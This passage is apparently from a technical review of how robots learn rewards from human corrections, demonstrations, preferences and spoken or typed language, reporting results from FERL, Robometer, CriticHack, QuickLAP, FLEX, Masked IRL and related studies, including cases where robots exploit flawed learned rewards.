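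When the arm moved and a cup was present, all the models wrongly gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. This included the relational model, even though its inputs describe each object separately. It succeeded only when the laptop moved, so it needed different evidence as well as a better description of the scene. FERL failed even with that evidence because its inputs contained too little information about the scene.

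The graph models' wide areas would keep a cup away from the laptop, but they could cause needless detours or cover the place where the robot has to put the cup down. Ngui and colleagues suggest that these models are less robust because they can mix any object's geometry into the feature. The relational model is more constrained because its designers chose in advance which relations it uses.

### An open or closed cup

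In the third scenario, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm away from the laptop while it held an open cup, then gave an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. They trained the network to give every state in a "no preference" trace the same value.

FERL had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The two graph models had almost no error with the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues conclude that graph models may be better at learning preferences that depend on an object's attributes. This scenario used only robot traces, so it doesn't show whether environment edits help with such preferences.

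In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) taught a robot similar preferences by having it ask people questions. The robot shows a person two situations, such as a full cup near a laptop and an empty cup near it, and asks which better respects one feature. It uses the answers to adjust that feature. For example, it can learn to give every distance from a stove the same value when the stove is cold. In simulations, the robot then learned a reward as accurate as the baseline methods did, with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. Twelve people also used the method successfully to teach their own preferences.

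Both methods need the relevant property among their inputs. Ngui and colleagues entered object types and attributes by hand. If they had included "open" but not "full", the network would receive the same input for a full open cup as for an empty one, and no trace or edit could teach the robot to treat the two differently. Designers would again have to list in advance what people might care about, this time as properties of objects. The researchers plan to replace the hand-entered attributes with learned descriptions of objects, which could cover more properties but would also give the network more chances to pick up a false correlation.

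The researchers also made all the traces themselves and left a user study for future work. They knew that moving the laptop would resolve the ambiguity, but someone who already has a hand on the robot's arm might not think of it.

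## Learning a reward from corrections without any given features

With a network that scores motions directly, nobody has to list features or teach them one at a time. Mehta and Losey (2022) trained such a network in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. It takes in the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, and outputs a reward, so higher numbers are better. People can teach it by giving full demonstrations, making corrections, or ranking motions they have watched.

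### Turning a correction into comparisons

The network gives every state s along a motion a reward r(s) between −1 and 1. The reward for the whole motion is the sum:

R(ξ) = Σ r(s)

Without feature totals, the robot cannot use the 2017 update rule. It learns from comparisons instead, much as Wang and Fitzgerald's value functions do. Suppose the robot is about to carry a mug over a laptop, and a person guides the arm around it. The robot compares the stretch of path the person guided with two kinds of alternative:

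- the stretch the robot had planned
- slightly distorted copies of the person's stretch

The person went to some trouble to change the planned stretch, so their version is probably better. They could also have guided the arm along any of the nearby copies, but they didn't. To make a copy, the robot adds random noise:

ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

Here λ contains a random number for each point, and the matrix M spreads each number smoothly to the neighbouring points. A deformed trajectory has the same form, with a person's push in place of the random numbers.

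Training uses the same formula and loss that FERL applies to the ordered pairs of states in its feature traces. The person's stretch replaces the state that should score higher, and the total reward R replaces the feature value.

Demonstrations work the same way, except that the robot distorts the whole motion. A ranking supplies the comparisons directly. The robot trains three networks separately on the same data and averages their rewards. It can also look for two motions that the networks rank differently and ask the person which is better.

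After each new input, the robot retrains the networks and searches for the trajectory between a fixed start and goal that has the highest total reward. Many methods with neural rewards do this search with reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error. Mehta and Losey avoid it because trying out bad motions beside a person would be slow and possibly unsafe.

Using the distorted copies requires a strong assumption, that a correction is better than everything close to it. Someone who wants the mug 20 centimetres further from the laptop may move it only 10. Comparing the correction with the planned stretch correctly favours more distance, but copies that pass slightly further from the laptop than the correction wrongly count as worse. The coactive learning experiments had already shown how much worse a robot can perform when it treats a small improvement as the best possible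 motion.

Accidental changes are still a problem. In the earlier example, a person pushed the arm away from their body and accidentally lowered it to a height of 0.5 metres. A neural reward can represent distance from the person, so the next plan can move away from them. But the correction doesn't show whether the person wanted the new distance, the new height or both. Copies of the corrected path that pass above or below it all count as worse, so the network also receives evidence that 0.5 metres is the preferred height.

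### Giving the robot all, one or none of the features

Mehta and Losey tested how much the method depends on prior knowledge, using a real six-joint UR10 arm and ten simulated humans. The arm had to reach a goal while staying close to the table, avoiding the space above a laptop, or keeping a cup upright. Each task had two relevant features, the distance to the goal and a feature describing how the arm should get there. They gave the robot both features, only the distance to the goal, or neither.

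The researchers compared three methods:

- Coactive learning adjusted the weights of whatever features the robot had.
- FERL first learned each missing feature from ten feature traces, then adjusted the weights.
- The neural reward took any given features as extra inputs.

Each method then received 20 inputs, one demonstration followed by 19 corrections. FERL also received traces, which brought its total to 30 inputs with one feature missing and 40 with two. The table compares the neural reward's regret after the last input with that of the other two methods.

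| Task | Both features given | One feature missing | No features given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the table | No significant difference | Lower than FERL, no significant difference from coactive | Lower than both |
| Avoid the laptop | Higher than FERL, no significant difference from coactive | Lower than both | Lower than both |
| Keep the cup upright | Higher than both | Lower than both | Lower than both |

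When the feature list was complete, the older methods only had to set two weights. The neural reward had the same two features among its inputs, but it first had to learn that they were the ones that mattered. When a feature was missing, coactive learning treated every correction as information about the distance to the goal.

A second experiment produced a similar pattern with 500 simulated humans, each giving one demonstration and ten preferences between pairs of motions. DemPref, which infers weights on given features, did better than the neural reward when it had all three relevant features and worse when it had only two. With one missing, its regret increased as it received more preferences, because it attributed them to the features it had.

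### Why FERL won one comparison and lost the other

FERL's worse performance seems to contradict Bobu and colleagues' finding that learning features separately led to more accurate rewards than learning everything at once, but the tests differed in several ways.

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL, which learned from demonstrations the researchers had recorded in advance. Mehta and Losey's network received 19 corrections, each a response to the robot's latest mistake. Such corrections are more informative than prerecorded demonstrations for fixing a particular motion.

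The researchers also measured different things. FERL's reward was much more accurate than deep IRL's across the arm's whole reach, but the resulting motions were only slightly better. Mehta and Losey scored only the robot's motion on the task it was learning. A network could do well on that measure with a reward that is right near the taught path and wrong elsewhere.

Bobu and colleagues also recorded traces from people, while Mehta and Losey used simulated humans who knew the true reward and gave corrections that optimised it. This made the assumption that a correction is better than all nearby alternatives close to true. It would not be for someone whose hand slips.

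The two sets of results suggest that learning a neural reward from corrections works well for a single task, and that separate features are more likely to help with the next one. Neither group tested this directly, for example by teaching both systems to avoid a laptop and then moving the laptop.

### Teaching without features in practice

In the user study, 15 participants, in three groups of five, taught a seven-joint Franka arm. The first group taught it to carry a cup close to the table, the second to reach a goal while staying away from the person, and the third to scoop with a cup and pour at a goal. The robot received no features. Each participant taught their group's task using four methods, with six inputs for each method.

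With Mehta and Losey's method, the six inputs were two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The researchers chose this mixture because it had produced lower regret in simulation than any one or two kinds of input. The three comparison methods were:

- behaviour cloning, which copies the person's actions without learning a reward
- adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations
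- a method developed for Atari games, which learns from demonstrations and preferences

The unified method had lower regret than all three when the robot had to stay away from the person (p < 0.05). In the other two tasks, it was significantly better than the two methods that learned a reward, but not significantly better than behaviour cloning. Participants rated it the best learner, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach, and they did not significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning. Waiting time may have affected their opinions, because the whole process took about 10 minutes with the unified method or behaviour cloning and more than 15 with the other two.

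The study supports combining several kinds of input when a robot starts with no given features. It is weak evidence about corrections in particular, because they made up only a third of the input. Participants didn't try FERL or coactive learning, so the comparison with feature-based methods still relies on simulated humans.

### What a robot loses without named features

A neural reward can represent preferences that a weighted sum of a few features cannot, such as keeping a mug about 20 centimetres above the table when height is the only relevant measurement. It is still limited by its inputs. Like FERL's networks, it cannot learn about speed from positions at a single moment.

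Its errors are also harder to notice. A designer can tell what the robot has learned from a large weight on height, but a network's thousands of parameters don't correspond to named features. The test for wasted effort doesn't work either, because finding the smaller push that would have had the same effect requires features. Disagreement among the three networks can indicate that the robot needs more data, but all three learn from the same corrections, so they may agree on a wrong explanation.

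*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports how large such hidden errors can be. Its three main tasks, all simulated, were the feeding task described earlier, moving the tip of a two-joint arm to a target, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers generated 324 motions for each task by mixing different amounts of random action into an expert's behaviour. They used a known true reward to label the better motion in every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained a small network to learn a reward from these labels, and used reinforcement learning to train a robot to maximise that reward.

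In the reaching task, the learned reward identified the better of two new motions 96.6 percent of the time, but a robot trained on it reached the target in only 10 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. In the scratching task, the learned reward identified the better motion in 92.8 percent of new pairs, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 1 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent for the one trained on the true reward.

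The reaching robot had folded its arm and was spinning. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning took the joints far beyond the speeds in that data. The spinning robot averaged 45.0 under the learned reward and the competent one averaged 3.4, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding high-reward behavior, and the fault was in the reward.

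Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 percent at feeding, but only from 0 to 1 percent at scratching. Scratching correctly depends on contact, movement since the last contact, and force. The network had all of these measurements but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This is a strong argument for teaching a robot some features separately, even if a network could in principle learn them on its own.

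Leaving out an input hurt the learned reward as much as leaving out a feature hurts a linear cost. In another version of the feeding task, the reward network had no information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent.

The numbers would probably be different for a robot that learns from corrections. Mehta and Losey's planner only looks for a path between a given start and goal, so it has less chance to find behaviour like spinning. A person can also correct bad behaviour when it appears, whereas the preference data in these experiments were fixed in advance. But the person will provide a few dozen comparisons at most, and some will be wrong. Adding errors to the preferences in these experiments led to much worse behaviour, even though the rewards still scored well on new pairs.

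*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a single false correlation. A simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. Each task had its own reward, trained on camera images, and the table shows how often that reward gave the higher score to the motion with the larger cube.

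| Task | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so for picking up and pulling, the learned reward depended mostly on colour. Training one reward on all four tasks together helped, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, but accuracy for picking up was still only 53 percent after the swap.

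Hwang and colleagues then added a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each preference. Their method splits the network's description of a motion into a part that matches the meaning of the reason and a remainder. It trains the first part to explain the preference and keeps the remainder from doing so. With the colours swapped, accuracy was at least 96 percent on all four tasks. A program generated both the preferences and the reasons, so we don't yet know how well the method works when people give vague or incomplete reasons.

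### A reward model trained on a million recordings

One response to the shortage of data is to train a reward model on recordings from many robots and reuse it for any task that can be described in words. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such model, Robometer. It takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It also predicts which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

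The model is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a network pretrained on images and text. Its training set, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot body, along with videos of people. Many show failed attempts, which earlier reward models could not easily use. In a successful demonstration, frame t of T can be labeled with progress t/T. A failed attempt has no such obvious label, since the robot may get halfway and then drop the object.

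Comparisons avoid this difficulty, because a failed attempt only has to rank below a successful one. Liang and colleagues build the pairs automatically, without asking people for preferences:

- two attempts at the same instruction, one of which got further
- two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the motion runs backwards

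The training loss sums the model's errors in predicting progress, success and which of two videos is better. Both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

The researchers tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which were in its training data. They measured how well its final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Most of the improvement over that version came from adding comparisons, which raised the score to 0.54 even without failed attempts. Including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

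Robometer's rewards also improved a real robot's performance. A general-purpose control model called π0 succeeded at a one-stage task in 20 percent of trials. After up to 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer, it succeeded in 85 percent, compared with 55 percent after training with RoboReward. In a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward.

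### Rewarding the wrong drawer

A higher success rate does not prove that a reward model measures the task correctly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward model. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

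The explanation uses the same exponential form as the noisily rational model. If training rewards a robot for high scores and penalises it for straying from its initial behaviour, the ideal result multiplies each motion's initial probability by exp(k × score), where k is the strength of the optimisation. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, so mild optimisation makes any outcome that scores above the average more common.

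The next table applies this to the robot's initial behaviour, with k = 2. It simplifies the calculation by giving every attempt the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score | Predicted share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Fails in some other way | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

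Robometer scored the right drawer slightly above the wrong one and both far above the remaining failures, so training replaced those failures with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. The usual test of a reward model, how often it ranks a random success above a random failure, would not reveal this. Robometer ranked the success higher 85 percent of the time, mostly because the other failures were easy to recognise, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt.

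The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, where training with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures from 8 to 24 percent of trials. Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only the robot's attempts from before training. On the drawer task, it predicts that training will increase wrong-drawer failures if their average score is higher than the average for all attempts. In a second task, where the robot stacked either the right cube or the wrong one, the check compares the average score of the wrong stacks with that of the correct ones. Its prediction was right in all nine of their studies. For training in simulation, they also found a repair, which puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place before Robometer scores the final images. The robot then got no credit for opening the upper drawer, and wrong-drawer failures no longer increased.

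Robometer's progress scores have a related weakness, because elapsed time predicts progress well in successful demonstrations. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models, including Robometer, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts, but the moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the motion had advanced more closely than whether the task's conditions were met.

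### Task success and one person's preferences

Robometer's published tests cover progress, success and failure, but none measures an individual's preferences about how a robot should do a task. In its training data, the preferred video is the one that better completes the instruction. Two successful demonstrations of carrying a mug to the table both end with a progress of 1, even if one carries the mug over a laptop.

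Reward models often overlook conditions in an instruction, so adding the preference there may not work. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe a robot told to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave the motion a high reward. On videos of real robots, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time for using tools. Guessing would match people's rankings 50 percent of the time. Robometer was not one of the three models. It was designed partly to make better use of failures, which Tian and colleagues consider the main gap in the training data. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models of this kind can also give the same motion contradictory rewards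 when someone paraphrases the instruction.

Further training might adapt a large reward model to a household. After Robometer was trained further on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, its ranking score on that kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The original Qwen model scored only 0.10 after the same training, so Robometer's earlier training on a million recordings had helped. But 11,000 recordings are far more than a resident could provide, and they too concerned success and failure.

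Tests that measure preferences separately from task completion have only recently appeared. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) has 312 simulated tasks that measure whether a robot completes the task and whether it does so in the way the person prefers. Current robot control models struggled to follow preferences they had not trained on, but could learn them from demonstrations. The benchmark evaluates the robot's behaviour, so it does not measure whether a reward model like Robometer would give a higher score to the motion a particular person wants.

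## Using language to name the features that matter

A push can show a robot how far to move a cup, but it seldom shows why. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may also lower it and tilt the cup. Saying "keep it away from the laptop" while pushing removes most of the ambiguity, but doesn't specify a distance or how long a detour the person would accept. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use a large language model to interpret such sentences and, depending on the system, change the feature weights, change the feature list, or mark which inputs to ignore.

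### Combining a push with a sentence

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2017 update rule to corrections in which a person pushes and speaks at the same time. The robot first computes the change in each feature total, ΔΦ, from the push. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, twice, each time with the person's sentence, a description of the features and the changes in their totals.

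The first query returns a mask r, which is 1 for each feature the sentence concerns and 0 for the rest. The second returns, for each feature, a proposed weight change s and a confidence m between 0 and 1. For "Stay away from the cones", the model should select only the cone feature and propose a large change with high confidence. For "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, it should select both features and propose smaller changes with less confidence.

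The robot treats s as a noisy reading of the gap between the person's true weight and its own current one. In terms of cost, the most probable new weight for each feature minimises

θΔΦ + (θ − θold)² / 2v + (s − (θ − θold))² / 2n

The first two terms come from the 2017 method, and the third is new. The variance v says how freely the weight may move. It equals the learning rate α if the mask selects the feature and is almost zero if it doesn't. The noise n says how far to distrust the sentence. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is k²(1 − m)²/m², where k is a fixed scale. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

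θnew = θold + (1 − w)(−vΔΦ) + w·s, with w = v / (v + n)

The result is a weighted average of the change inferred from the push and the change inferred from the sentence. The weight w has the same form as the gain in a Kalman filter.

In an earlier example with α = 0.5, a downward push raised the height weight by 0.15 and accidentally lowered the tilt weight by 0.05. Suppose the person also says "lower, please", the mask selects only height, and the language model proposes raising its weight by 0.45. With k = 1, the outcome depends on the model's confidence:

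| Confidence m | Share of the sentence w | Increase in the height weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.44 |

The tilt weight hardly changes in any of these cases. The mask therefore serves the same purpose as updating one feature at a time, but it relies on the person's words instead of on which feature's total changed most, and it can select several features.

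To keep the weights stable, the researchers limit each proposed change to five times the size of the change in that feature's total, so a sentence cannot affect a feature whose total the push did not change. If someone pushes the arm sideways without tilting the cup and adds "and keep it upright", the weight on tilt does not change. The formula also treats the push and the sentence as separate evidence, although the language model already receives the push's effects as input. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's proposals are unbiased and its confidence is meaningful, and they list better calibration as an open problem.

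### How much the words helped

Most of the tests used a simulated car with six features: speed, position in the lane, leaving the road, and distance from cones, other cars and puddles. A simulated driver corrected the car four times when it came too close to a cone, using one of six phrases ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table gives the error in the learned weights, after scaling the learned and true weights to the same length.

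| Scene | Push only | Push and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

QuickLAP reduced the error by 70 percent or more compared with pushes alone in the two simpler scenes, but by only 23 and 35 percent in the scenes with other cars. One likely reason for the smaller reductions is that every phrase was about avoiding cones, while the simulated driver cared even more about avoiding cars. Specific phrases worked best, but vague ones still helped. Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.51 with pushes alone.

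In a simulated reaching task, where a robot arm had to carry an object around a block, adding only the mask barely reduced the error, from 0.102 with pushes alone to 0.100. The full method reduced it to 0.044. A version that left the push out of the weight update did just as well, at 0.043, but its language model still received information about how the push had changed the features. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld that information as well, the error rose sharply because the model could no longer identify what "Be careful" referred to.

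The push mattered more with real people. Fifteen non-experts taught the simulated car with a steering wheel, pedals and a microphone. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than pushes alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only update (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable (p = 0.023) and more collaborative (p = 0.029) than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Unlike the simulated driver, people often described a manoeuvre, such as "move to the right lane", instead of a preference. No feature corresponds to that, so the robot did better when it could also learn from the steering.

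In a smaller study, 12 experts corrected a simulated Franka arm with a hand-held controller, and both language versions did better than pushes alone. Nobody has yet tested the method with someone pushing a real arm. It could be too slow there, because recording, transcribing and interpreting a sentence took roughly three to six seconds, and the arm tasks in the 2017 experiments lasted only 15 seconds.

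### When no feature matches the sentence

Some errors did little harm. When one participant's "cone" came out as "coin", the language model interpreted it correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin. Another participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and those words kept the robot from learning the opposite of what they wanted. These are single cases, and the researchers did not measure how often contradictory input leads to a wrong update.

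A missing feature is harder to deal with. Designers wrote QuickLAP's features in advance, and the language model can only choose from that list. If a passenger says "don't brake so hard", the closest feature is speed, so the model may change the car's preferred speed when the passenger only minded the braking. Or it may select no feature, in which case the weights hardly change, which at least avoids unintended learning.

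An empty mask could also reveal missing features that wasted effort cannot. If the person who pushes the arm down because it blocks the television also says "I can't see the screen", the words show that the correction isn't about height. QuickLAP doesn't use the mask this way and leaves creating new features to future work.

### Editing the feature list

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduces a system called FLEX, which lets a sentence change the feature list itself. People type their corrections after watching the robot's motion. FLEX uses the sentence only to decide which features the robot should have, and then learns their weights from demonstrations. For each correction, the language model considers three kinds of edit, in this order:

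- ADD creates a missing feature. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a robot without a laptop feature gets one.
- GENERALIZE broadens a feature that is too narrow. The model first writes down the purpose of the correction, here to protect electronics from spills, then replaces the laptop feature with one that covers every electronic device.
- MASK removes a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

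This order lets FLEX broaden a feature it has just added, and decide what to remove after the other features are final. The model evaluates features for removal one at a time because requesting the whole list at once gave less consistent answers.

The language model writes a short Python function to compute each new feature. It works from an example function that finds all objects with a given name or property, measures the gripper's horizontal distance from each, and adds up, over the whole motion, how far the gripper comes inside a 40-centimetre margin. The person doesn't have to guide the arm through feature traces, and the feature still applies when an object moves because the function looks up the object's current position.

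Five successive scenes show how the edits build on one another. The robot is carrying coffee, and the person wants it to avoid all electronics.

| Objects in the scene | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add a bowl feature |
| Bowl, laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add a laptop feature |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Remove the bowl feature |
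| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| Phone | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Broaden laptop to electronics |

The first correction is the person's own mistake, and it does no visible harm until the bowl and the laptop overlap. In the fourth scene, the robot has no feature for phones and avoids the phone only because the laptop is in the same place. Its behaviour looks right until someone takes the laptop away.

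The example function also averages the feature over all matching objects. As a side effect, passing over a laptop adds only half as much to the feature when a phone is lying at the far end of the table as when the laptop is the only device. Unless new demonstrations raised the weight, the robot would take less care around each device as more devices appeared.

### Three kinds of edit against one

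The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives. The first, ALGAE, can only add features; Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. The second started with an exhaustive list and could only remove features. The third asked the language model for a whole new list in a single step. The researchers ran the comparison in a simulated grid, where the starting feature list was wrong in seven different ways. The table gives the true reward of the resulting behaviour, where 1 is the best possible and 0 the worst.

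| Edits needed | Add only | Remove only | New list in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

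The one-step method is a more informative comparison than the methods limited to one kind of edit, which predictably fail when a scene needs another. It could make any change and used the same language model. It scored 0.99 when it had to add one feature and remove another, but only 0.64 when it had to add one and remove none. Splitting the request into separate decisions made the results much more consistent.

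In 105 separate trials of each type of edit, the model got ADD wrong 8.6 percent of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7 percent and MASK 3.8 percent. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. FLEX's high scores suggest that many such errors have little effect in small scenes, perhaps because the robot can learn from demonstrations to give a useless feature a weight near zero.

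FLEX also worked over sequences of five corrections on a simulated Franka arm, which carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near flammable objects, or a bowling ball near fragile objects. It learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the scenes changed, while all three alternatives got worse with more corrections.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for how well it did the task (p = 0.035), understood what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoided unwanted changes (p = 0.047). Compared with the remove-only method, the difference was significant only for understanding (p = 0.031). The researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real Franka, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. No participant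 provided both the corrections and the demonstrations that set the robot's weights.

### Preferences that common sense gets wrong

FLEX's language model can write features only from the objects and properties in a written description of the scene. Someone still has to prepare that description, as with the object attributes in FERRET, the system that learns from scene edits. In the coffee scenes, the description already labelled the laptop and the phone as electronic.

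The properties also have to match the person's reasons. The tests used only preferences that most people share, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. For example, someone may want the coffee kept away from their laptop but not mind it passing over an old calculator. After they say "Don't spill on my laptop", FLEX might broaden the feature to all electronics and make needless detours. It has no edit that narrows a feature, so it would have to remove the electronics feature and add one for the laptop again.

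FLEX also doesn't use what a sentence conveys about weights. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can learn only that the laptop matters, which is not new information. QuickLAP could use the same sentence to raise the laptop weight, but it could not have added the laptop feature. Nobody has yet combined the two methods.

### Training a reward to ignore the rest

A robot without a feature list can also use language. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to score each state of the robot from demonstrations and a written instruction. The state had 19 numbers: 12 for the gripper's position and orientation, and seven for the positions of a person, a laptop and the table. With only a few demonstrations, the network might base its score on a coincidence, such as how high the table was in the demonstrations where someone avoided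 the laptop.

A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the network if its reward r changes when that number is irrelevant:

L = L_demonstrations + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

The sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and the numbers in each state. L_demonstrations is the usual maximum-entropy loss. Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", and the network's reward for a state falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the noise changes the table's height. The penalty for the table's height is 0.4 before multiplying by λ, and training reduces this penalty by making the reward depend less on the table.

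The obvious alternative is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the network. This worked well when the researchers supplied correct masks but poorly with masks from the language model, because the network could not recover a number that the model had wrongly removed. With the penalty, training on the demonstrations can still partly correct a wrong mask. In simulation, a network that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty method. On a real Franka arm, the penalty method's regret was 45 percent lower than that network's with masks from the language model, and 59 percent lower with correct masks.

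When an instruction is vague, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If someone says "Stay away" and their path curves around the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". It found the right meaning in 76 percent of cases. The masks improved as well:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
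|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by the model | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Omitting a relevant number from the mask is worse than including an irrelevant one, because training then pushes the network to ignore something the person cares about. If the mask includes an irrelevant number, the network only gets less help learning to ignore it. After clarification, the masks still missed 12 percent of the relevant numbers.

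### Indifference and inattention

A person can also fail to teach the robot about a feature already on its list. Suppose someone demonstrates three times how to carry a cup past a laptop. They keep the cup level each time, but pass the laptop at distances of 10, 35 and 60 centimetres. They may not mind how close the cup comes, or they may have been too busy keeping it level to think about the distance.

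*Robots That Know What to Ask* explains why the demonstrations cannot settle this. Its model gives each feature its own β, which describes how carefully the person attended to that feature:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. The laptop term disappears whether the person is indifferent to the laptop (θᵢ = 0) or cares about it but wasn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind would not restore it. Standard methods assume the same β for every feature, so they treat inattention as indifference and give the laptop a low weight.

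The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, treats a feature as possibly under-taught when its total varies widely between demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulated people attending to each possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature's total varied when the simulated person attended to it and when they didn't. The robot compares new demonstrations with these records, finds the most probable set of under-taught features, and asks about them.

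This test can miss a feature that stayed constant for some other reason. If the laptop was always at the far end of the table, its distance may have varied little even though nobody was thinking about it.

Features that don't matter vary too, and asking people about all of them would waste their time. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. In one simulation, the robot had features for a laptop, the table, a person and the cup's tilt, plus four distractors: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The simulated teacher was indifferent to all the distractors, so the simulation did not test what happens when the filter removes something that matters. For example, a resident might want the coffee kept away from an heirloom bowl. If the model dropped the bowl from the list, the robot would never ask about it.

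The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two relevant features, then up to five more that focused on the features the robot asked about. Without distractors, the robot learned a better reward than one that asked about random features, and did nearly as well as one that was given the list of under-taught features. The size of the advantage depended on which feature the teacher had neglected. When it was height above the table, performance was high from the start, because paths that satisfied the other three preferences tended to stay low anyway. With the distractors and the filter, the method matched or beat random questions in every case.

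### What people did when the robot named a feature

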